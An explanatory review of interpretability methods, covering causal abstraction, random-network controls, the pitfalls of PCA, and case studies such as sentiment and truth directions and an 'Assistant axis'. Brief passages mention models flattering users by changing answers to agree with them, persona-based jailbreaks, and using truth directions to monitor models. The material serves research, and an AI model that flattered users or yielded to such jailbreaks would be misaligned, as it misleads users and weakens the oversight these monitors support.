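DAS uses only rotations, but the general definition of a causal match between an algorithm and a network doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, one can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the inputs from the activations and pair each patch with an activation that gives the required answer, so the map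 performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps to find the name-order variable from the IOI task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on test examples even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

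The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's own performance and approached 100% only when training was complete. Good results from linear DAS are therefore more informative than equally good results from a very flexible map. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% for the hypothesis that the network only passes along the first object, probably because they were too small.

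Linear maps would miss a variable that the model represents non-linearly, but this may not be a major limitation in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several linear dimensions.

Linear maps can still produce spurious matches, as the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer suggests. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can also combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps raise the risk of spurious results, such as a subject's gender appearing to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

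### Random networks as controls

If a method finds an equally good explanation in a network with random weights, its success in a trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

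One runs the same method on the trained network and on B randomised versions of it, then calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If all 20 scored 100%, as random models did with Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, a score of 100% in the trained model would give p = 1.

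The paper applies the test to linear classifiers that predict properties of text from activations. For the sentiment of film reviews, classifiers on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did. The test measures what training added, so a layer can fail the test and still contain the information. Much of that information is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

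Randomising one block is a control that tests whether that block's learned weights matter, while shuffling the labels tests whether the method would fit anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests using partly trained models and random rotations of the activations as controls. Makelov and colleagues in effect ran a single-block control when they replaced one MLP layer's weights with random ones. The original direction failed this control, because they found an even stronger direction with the random weights.

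Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pathway could depend on trained weights, and so outperform the random networks, even if the model never uses it on ordinary text.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

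- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching doesn't activate dormant parallel pathways.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

The main assumptions of DAS are that the search finds a genuine match and that the match still holds under intervention. High interchange accuracy doesn't test either assumption.

Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, researchers would list their assumptions, test at least one or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. They borrow this practice from econometrics, where it hasn't ended disputes about causes but has clarified what people disagree about.

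They examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the coders for that audit saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen such a section in the main text. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The audits are therefore modest evidence that papers commonly omit such a section.

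Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate. Reporting specific tests would make them more useful. For a DAS direction, a researcher could state the assumption that patching activates no dormant pathway, then report the clamping result and the score in randomised networks. The researcher could add that clamping would probably miss a pathway whose activations stay in range.

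## What do principal components show, and when do they mislead?

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the model's output, so unlike DAS, it can't select directions based on how much patching them changes that output. For the same reason, PCA can't show which directions the model uses. Barez and colleagues recount that Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

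### From activations to components

PCA takes four steps:

1. Collect n activations, h₁ to hₙ, and subtract their average, μ, from each. This is called centring.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together:

   C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv.
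4. Sort them by their eigenvalues, λ, from largest to smallest.

The variance of the activations along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximises it. That eigenvector is the first principal component. The second component has the largest variance of any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each eigenvalue equals the variance along its component, so the share of variance that component k explains is

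λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

Because PCA uses the data only through the covariance matrix C, very different datasets can have the same components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three sets of points for which PCA returns the same two axes: a single cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Two features 60 degrees apart

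Suppose that a network represents "this text is legal" and "this text is in French" along two directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart. Each feature is active at strength 1 on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. If the horizontal axis runs midway between them, the directions are

legal = (0.87, 0.5)

French = (0.87, −0.5)

A feature that is on 5% of the time has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Adding the two features' contributions gives a covariance matrix with 0.0475 × 1.5 and 0.0475 × 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first component is therefore the horizontal axis, 30 degrees from each feature, and it explains 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75% of the variance. These are the readings along the two components, before centring:

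| Active features | Share of inputs | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Legal only | 4.75% | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| French only | 4.75% | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Both | 0.25% | 1.73 | 0 |

The first component has the same value for a legal text as for a French one. The second component distinguishes them, but its value is the same when both features are active as when neither is. Neither component corresponds to a feature, even though together they preserve all the information.

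The 0.0475 cancels out of the 75%, so the result would be the same if each feature were active on half of all inputs. A scatter plot would show two arms extending from the origin, because the features are rarely active together. The covariance matrix doesn't capture this pattern, but sparse autoencoders are designed to use it.

PCA cannot reliably recover even perpendicular features if their variances are equal. The variance is then the same in every direction, so every direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and random variation in the sample determines which axes PCA returns.

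PCA recovers perpendicular features when their variances differ. If French texts made up 10% of the inputs instead of 5%, the French feature's variance would be 0.09. The first component would then line up with the French feature (65% of the variance) and the second with the legal feature (35%).

PCA's first component also lies close to a feature that dominates the variance, even if the features aren't perpendicular. Suppose the French and legal features are at the original angle of 60 degrees, half of the inputs are in French, and 5% are legal. The first component is then only 5 degrees from French and explains 89% of the variance. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, which leaves it 35 degrees from legal. So even when the first component is readable, the next one may not be.

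PCA returns at most 768 components for a 768-dimensional residual stream, so if the stream contains thousands of features in superposition, most can't have their own component.

### General text, task prompts and paired differences

In the last example, changing the mix of texts rotated the first component by 25 degrees, although the network stayed the same. A component therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network, and researchers use three quite different kinds of dataset.

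Anything the model represents can contribute to the variance in its activations on general text. The first components tend to reflect whatever is largest or most common, which may not be anything the researcher had in mind.

Prompts for a single task differ in fewer ways. For IOI, centring removes whatever all the prompts share, including the fact that a name repeats. The remaining variation includes the position of the repeated name, but also the names themselves, the objects and the wording of the template. Any of these could dominate the first component.

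The third option is to run PCA on differences between paired prompts. If features are linear, subtracting one activation from the other gives

h − h′ ≈ (α₁ − α₁′)φ₁ + (α₂ − α₂′)φ₂ + …

Every feature with the same strength in both prompts cancels out. If the prompts differ only in the order of the names, most of what is left should concern that order. This is the closest PCA comes to a search for a named feature, because the researcher chooses the feature by choosing the pairs and uses PCA only to find its direction. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) describes a similar comparison by researchers there. They compared activations for pairs of sentences about commonplace, improbable and impossible events to find out how well several open models distinguish these categories internally.

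Centring can remove the feature this method is meant to find. If one always subtracts the second prompt's activation from the first's, and the feature changes by the same amount each time, every difference is the same vector plus noise. Centring subtracts that vector and leaves only the noise. One can avoid this by using the average difference itself, skipping centring, or reversing the subtraction for a random half of the pairs.

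Paired prompts also can't separate properties that always change together. If every impossible sentence in a dataset were longer than its commonplace partner, the first component might track length.

### A few very large activations

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five "rogue dimensions" (individual coordinates of the activations) dominated measures of how similar two activations are in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

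Centring removes a large constant before PCA, but the rogue dimensions also had unusually high variance, which centring does not remove. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, similarities calculated from the remaining 767 coordinates explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities.

They then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that contributed most to similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These rogue dimensions mostly followed punctuation and a token's position in the text. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation largely corrected the similarity measures.

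The same problem is more extreme in newer models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations, extreme values that hardly depend on the input and appear in a few fixed coordinates. They occur at attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations are the main reason middle-layer activations appear to occupy only a few directions.

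A few tokens can dominate the first principal component because variance depends on squared distance from the mean. If one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the others have zero, that coordinate's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the remaining variance in the activations totals 1,000, the first component explains about 91% of the variance and distinguishes 1% of the tokens from the rest.

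Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance the first principal component explained on Wikipedia text in the middle layers of ten models. The share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was 97% in GPT-2. It also varied by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer.

A common precaution is to leave out the first token of each text. In Llama-3.1-8B this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, presumably because massive activations also occur at other positions. A more general remedy is to remove the first component, which carries very little information about the content of the text, and analyse what remains. Delisle and Tan do this before training sparse autoencoders, then add the component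 back before the activations return to the model, because the model's attention sinks depend on it.

### Components that track vector length

Principal components can mislead even when unusual tokens are excluded. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The statements included "This sentence is false", descriptions of square circles, and coherent controls. Lee recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, so every activation came from the same point in the task.

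At layer 12, the first component explained 92.2% of the variance, but it had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activation vector. When Lee rescaled every activation to length 1 and repeated the analysis, the first component's share fell to 26.1%. Each layer rescales its input before processing it, so a difference in length alone barely affects what that layer computes.

The PCA plots also missed information that a linear classifier could find. They showed no clean separation between the four kinds of statement at any of the four depths Lee plotted. Yet a linear classifier could tell coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.79 at layer 18 (guessing would give 0.5). Lee tested each classifier on groups of statements that it had not seen in training, and classifiers that used only the wording or the number of tokens reached at most 0.54.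 The study was small, and the classifier may have picked up some other difference between controls and targets, because all the coherent statements were controls. Still, an absence of clusters on a plot of two components is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a distinction.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce orderly shapes from data with no interesting structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that takes one random step after another in a space with far more dimensions than steps. One might expect the variance to be spread evenly over many components. They proved instead that for a long walk, component k explains a share of

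6 / (π²k²)

This is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The walk's position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to

cos(πkt / n)

So the first component is half a wave, the second a full wave, and the third a wave and a half. Plotting the second against the first gives a smooth U shape, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves very closely.

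This happens because points close together in time are also close together in space. The largest difference in the data is between the beginning and the end of the walk, and the next largest is between the middle and the two ends. Someone who saw the U shape without knowing this might conclude that the process had an early phase, a turning point and a late phase.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights change during training and found that the principal component variances in real training runs resembled those of a random walk with drift. Activations can form similar sequences, such as one token's residual stream across layers or one prompt's activations across successive training checkpoints.

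Smoothness produces waves in other data too. Dyer and Kording wrote their article as a commentary on a 2023 paper by Shinn, which showed that PCA finds oscillations in signals that merely change smoothly or occur at slightly different times. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, a neuroscience paper, explains the effect of timing. Suppose that every neuron carries the same signal, z(t), with its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Then neuron i's activity is

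aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The second term varies between neurons independently of the first, so PCA produces an extra component shaped like the signal's rate of change, even though there is only one signal.

A curve of this kind may still reflect real stages. One check is to shuffle the steps between successive points, add them up again in the new order, and repeat the PCA. If the shuffled path gives much the same curve, the original curve is not evidence of stages. Shuffling the points themselves would not work, because PCA ignores their order.

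### Small variance, large effect

Suppose an activation has two perpendicular coordinates, x with a standard deviation of 10 and y with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network outputs y. The first principal component is x, which explains 99.75% of the variance but has no effect on the output.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested how much this matters in GPT-2 by keeping only the leading principal components of the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8. The test measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

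| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled the model's perplexity. Salfati concludes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to that direction, and that PCA measures only the variance.

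That formula doesn't quite explain the table. Salfati also found that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was about the same in every direction. If so, the formula implies that importance is about as concentrated as variance, and eight components should have been nearly enough. Massive activations are a likelier explanation. If most of GPT-2's variance comes from a few extreme tokens, keeping 95% of it may preserve those tokens and discard most of what distinguishes ordinary ones. The experiment is good evidence that a high share of explained variance doesn't mean the model can do without the rest, but weaker evidence that any particular low-variance direction is important.

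*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last residual stream into logits. Changing the stream along the matrix's smallest singular directions moves the logits least, yet these directions account for a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidates for the next token. A method that ranks directions by size would put them last. The paper recommends measuring a direction's importance by its effect on the prediction.

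High variance may be a reasonable guide to where to look, but it doesn't distinguish directions that represent named concepts from other directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared about 1,000 directions per block on 32 stories, including principal components, random directions and 64 concept vectors, which are meant to represent named concepts. The concept vectors varied more across tokens than random directions did. The MLP layers also tended to amplify high-variance directions more, or shrink them less, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.88. But in the middle blocks, the layers amplified or shrank a concept vector almost exactly as much as a principal component of similar variance.

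A principal component can strongly affect a model's output without containing everything the model represents about a property. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction found by PCA changed the language of a model's output, but removing that direction did not completely erase the model's information about language.

### Features of the activations or of the model?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that these problems can arise with any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA, sparse autoencoders and reading single neurons. Such methods look for features of the activations, which describe the data compactly. Researchers want features of the model, which make the model's own computation simple to describe, and these may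 differ from the features of the activations.

The number-copying network from the discussion of DAS shows how principal components can mislead. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and only the third affects the output. PCA returns (1, 0, 1)/√2, which explains all of the variance. Patching along this component changes the output exactly as it should, and the component gives no weight to the dormant second unit, which never varies. But it gives the first and third units equal weight, even though the first is disconnected from the output. The first and third units are always equal, so no amount of activation data could reveal this, and one has to look at the output weights.

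Chughtai and Bushnaq give four examples of their own:

- A model receives two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats them as unrelated, but the curve still appears in its activations.
- The activations lie along a curve that a sparse autoencoder divides into 500 short segments. The model divides it into 100, with finer divisions where its later computations need them.
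- A model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder learns "blue square" and the three other combinations, because then only one entry is active at a time.
- Ten neurons together approximate x². The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activity, and nothing in the activity itself marks that direction out.

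PCA might do better than a sparse autoencoder on the coloured shapes. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have different variances, the principal components will line up with them. But they would line up even if the model's later layers used the four combinations of colour and shape instead, so PCA's success would be a coincidence.

The x² example poses the most serious problem for PCA, because real layers compute many functions at once. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons used for each function. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace in which perhaps one direction matters. The other directions would still be active on related inputs, so they might look interpretable to someone who read only the texts that activate them most. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that a model's features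 need not form a dictionary for its activations. In the x² example, projecting onto the right direction gives the feature's value, but that value isn't enough to reconstruct the neurons' activity.

One objection from readers of the post was that an intervention can separate the two kinds of feature, because if changing a direction has the expected effect on the output, the model uses that direction. The reply was that this test gives some evidence but can't distinguish a true feature from a direction that is merely close to one. The copying network supports the reply, since patching its principal component gives a perfect result.

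Another commenter argued that finding "red square" instead of "red" and "square" is still progress, because the aim is to translate the model's representations into human terms, and either version does that. The reply was that this argument would also justify using raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly. Every feature is some combination of neurons, so the whole task is to work out which combinations the model uses. The reply seems right if the goal is to explain how a model computes something. It is less persuasive if the goal is only to find out what information a layer contains, because a readable direction can be useful for that whether or not the model uses it in that form.

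The "may be" in the post's title is warranted, since its authors agreed with a commenter that the examples were not conclusive. They also accepted that the standard versions of some methods that use several layers share many of the same problems.

They propose including information about how the model uses its activations, such as weights or gradients. One commenter showed that this solves the x² example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the ten neurons is always a multiple of the output weights, so the gradients all lie on one line, and running PCA on them instead of the activations finds the right direction. In a language model, the gradients depend on the prompt and the output being measured, so they won't lie on a single line. Another participant had tried optimising similar gradient-based scores for sparsity in a different project and found training brittle and difficult.

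## Where have patching and PCA found a readable feature?

The clearest successes come when researchers arranged the data so that one property accounted for most of the variation. They could then use PCA or a similar method to find the property's direction, and an intervention to test whether the model used it.

### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways. Two of these, the first principal component and the line between the centres of two clusters, used no labels. The other three were the difference between the average positive and negative activations, a linear classifier (logistic regression), and DAS.

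The five directions were largely similar. In GPT-2 small's first layer, their cosine similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with about 0.02 at most for a random direction. The principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean difference and 0.80 with the DAS direction. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees, so the directions are related but not interchangeable.

The researchers then patched along each kind of direction in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, first using reviews with new adjectives and then 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. The table gives each method's best layer. A shift of 100% appears to mean that the logit difference fully reversed.

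| Direction | Shift, template reviews | Answers flipped | Shift, real reviews | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear classifier | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Clustering | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

PCA found a direction that affects sentiment, but its effect was the weakest of the five directions. DAS's direction had the strongest effect, but this is harder to interpret because DAS was trained to find large effects. Still, the direction it learned from templates flipped more than half of the answers on real reviews, so DAS had not merely memorised the templates. Its flip rate on real reviews fell to 49.0% when it was given two dimensions instead of one, and to 39.4% with three.

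In Pythia-2.8B, removing the sentiment direction found by DAS from every token at every layer cut accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was specific to this direction, since removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the model stores a summary of the preceding phrase there.

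Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or the main component of several more specific ones.

### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching to choose where to look for a representation of truth in LLaMA-2 models, and PCA to reveal it. They gave the models a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then patched in activations from a prompt that said "Toronto" instead. Patching affected the model's answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the final token, where the model gives its answer. They studied the end of the statement because by then the model has read the whole claim but has not yet answered.

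At that site, the top two principal components separated true statements from false ones in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers had written statements that varied little in structure or subject, so truth could dominate the variance. When they used the statement's last word instead of its full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, for example putting all those ending in "China" together.

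They intervened with directions calculated from labelled statements, not with the principal components themselves. They added these directions to the activations of false statements or subtracted them from those of true ones. The test statements were about the meanings of Spanish words, a topic absent from the training data. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as genuine ones of the opposite kind. Each cell gives the result for making false statements look true, then the result for making true statements look false.

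| Training data | Mean difference, 13B | Linear classifier, 13B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The linear classifiers were about as accurate as the mean differences at recognising true Spanish statements, yet in the 13B model their directions had much weaker effects. Marks and Tegmark explain that this can happen when the truth direction is not perpendicular to some other feature that varies in the data. The classifier then tilts away from that feature to separate the classes more cleanly, so it classifies well but its direction differs from the truth direction.

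The last row of the table complicates the truth interpretation, because that direction came from text that made no factual claims and differed only in how probable its last token was. Truth and probability were correlated at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so some of the effect in the other rows may also come from probability. Probability can't explain all the results, though, because classifiers trained on likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

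Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model might learn such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so telling true from false helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

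### Where truth directions fail

A direction that separates true from false statements in one dataset may track something else that coincides with truth there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's classifiers with one given only the wording. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording-only classifier scored 0%, the 13B model's classifier 7% and the 70B model's 55%. The 13B classifier had probably learned something like "the bigger number comes first", which fits the true statements in the first set and the false ones in the second. When trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on Spanish words, both models' classifiers scored 97%, and the wording-only classifier scored 49%.

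The layer matters as well. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained classifiers at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these classifiers almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but by the middle layers they ranked them correctly.

Even there, the classifiers failed on harder statements. One trained to check how many of two cities were in a country scored barely above chance when the list had five cities (AUROC 0.57). A classifier trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction.

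*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* concludes from such failures that models have no universal truth signal. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this doesn't follow. In Llama-3.3-70B, classifiers trained on any of five kinds of truth, including logical and fictional truth, transferred well to the others. They did little better than guessing at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. But a classifier trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on any single dataset had not found. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) likewise found that training on several datasets greatly improved transfer in instruction-tuned models.

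The general direction may be more useful for monitoring a model than for explaining it. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for the right answer, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction also mixed factual truth with sycophancy, and the questions didn't test sycophancy.

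### Days and months on a circle

Some features take more than one direction to represent. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so telling them apart requires the second. With both coordinates, "two days later" is a rotation of 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday just as it takes Monday to Wednesday.

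*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines when a feature is genuinely multi-dimensional. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while different dog breeds might never occur together. A circular feature is irreducible because its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing one narrows the other to two values, and rotating the axes doesn't change this.

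To find such features without specifying them in advance, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations using only one group at a time, and ran PCA on the reconstructions. In GPT-2 small, this revealed circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the whole group was active. The three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

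A visible circle doesn't show that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 small correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of them, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions.

Engels and colleagues therefore intervened in the two larger models. They took the first five principal components at the day or month token and fitted a linear map from them to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. In Mistral, when they tried points away from the circle's edge, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle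 encodes the day.

Patching the circle also usually worked better than patching all five components, which is surprising because the five components contain the circle. But the comparison is uneven, because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation in place, including any other copies of the original day, while the circle patch averaged those copies out.

The plane found through SAE latents is a stricter test because it was not chosen using the arithmetic questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the day within this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, where negative values favour the new answer. A circle fitted directly to the questions gave −2.58. When both circles were reused at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted circle no longer worked, giving 0.03.

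The method found few other interpretable features of this kind. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

### Nuclear physics

In a small network trained on physics data, researchers can check the components in a different way, by comparing them with an established theory. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The principal components of the learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix. The researchers gave two kinds of evidence on whether the components were meaningful.

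First, they kept only the leading components at a given layer, set the rest to zero, and ran the remainder of the network. Relatively few components recovered most of the accuracy. GPT-2 did much worse on Salfati's version of this test. A good result shows that the leading subspace is sufficient, but not that its individual axes mean anything, because rotating the axes within that subspace would give exactly the same predictions.

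Second, the components had structure that the wave-shaped artefacts of smooth data would not produce. One component separated even numbers of protons from odd ones. A slow wave can't do this, because it gives 50 and 51 nearly the same value. The split also makes physical sense, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. Let d be the average distance between two groups of vectors. The ratio

2 d(even, odd) / (d(even, even) + d(odd, odd))

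tracked how well a network predicted nuclei outside its training data.

Kitouni and colleagues also altered the helix. Lengthening it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it made them fall more steeply on either side of the most stable nuclei. These changes resemble two terms in the standard formula for binding energy. The helix appeared only in networks trained to predict binding energy, so it did not come from the number sequence alone.

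In the layer before the output, the first principal component rose with the total number of particles, the seventh alternated between even and odd, and the fifth had a staircase pattern like the one that nuclear shell theory predicts. The researchers chose these matches by cosine similarity and judged them partly by eye, so they are weaker evidence than the interventions. The matches also depended on decades of existing theory, and in a field without such theory, a staircase in the fifth component might be hard to interpret.

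### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The method has also worked in a production language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

The researchers averaged the residual stream over many texts for each count from 1 to 150, and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance. The averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line along a single "line length" direction, even though a linear readout predicted the count with R² = 0.985. A curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable within a small region, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to do so.

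PCA tends to produce waves from any smooth sequence, so the curve's shape is weak evidence by itself. The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the subspace greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. On a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, changing the count within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried patching and linear classifiers alone and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. They found the character count only after examining the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers.

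The result may not fully hold in other models. In the model studied in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing a helix that represented the count had little effect at ordinary line widths, but caused more errors as lines got wider.

### The Assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked each of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role and ran PCA on the averages.

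In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and reviewer. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Each model's default persona lay near one extreme of this component but well inside the range of the other components, so the researchers interpreted the first component as similarity to the Assistant. Later components were harder to describe and less consistent across models. The roles' positions along Gemma's third component were almost uncorrelated with their positions along the other two models' third components.

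Most interventions used the difference between the default persona and the average role, which had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component in each model's middle layer. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim a human or other identity. Limiting how far activations could move away from the Assistant reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The estimated reduction may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same kinds of tests to choose the settings.

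Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages over PCA for new models, because the first component may not be the Assistant axis.

### What the successes have in common

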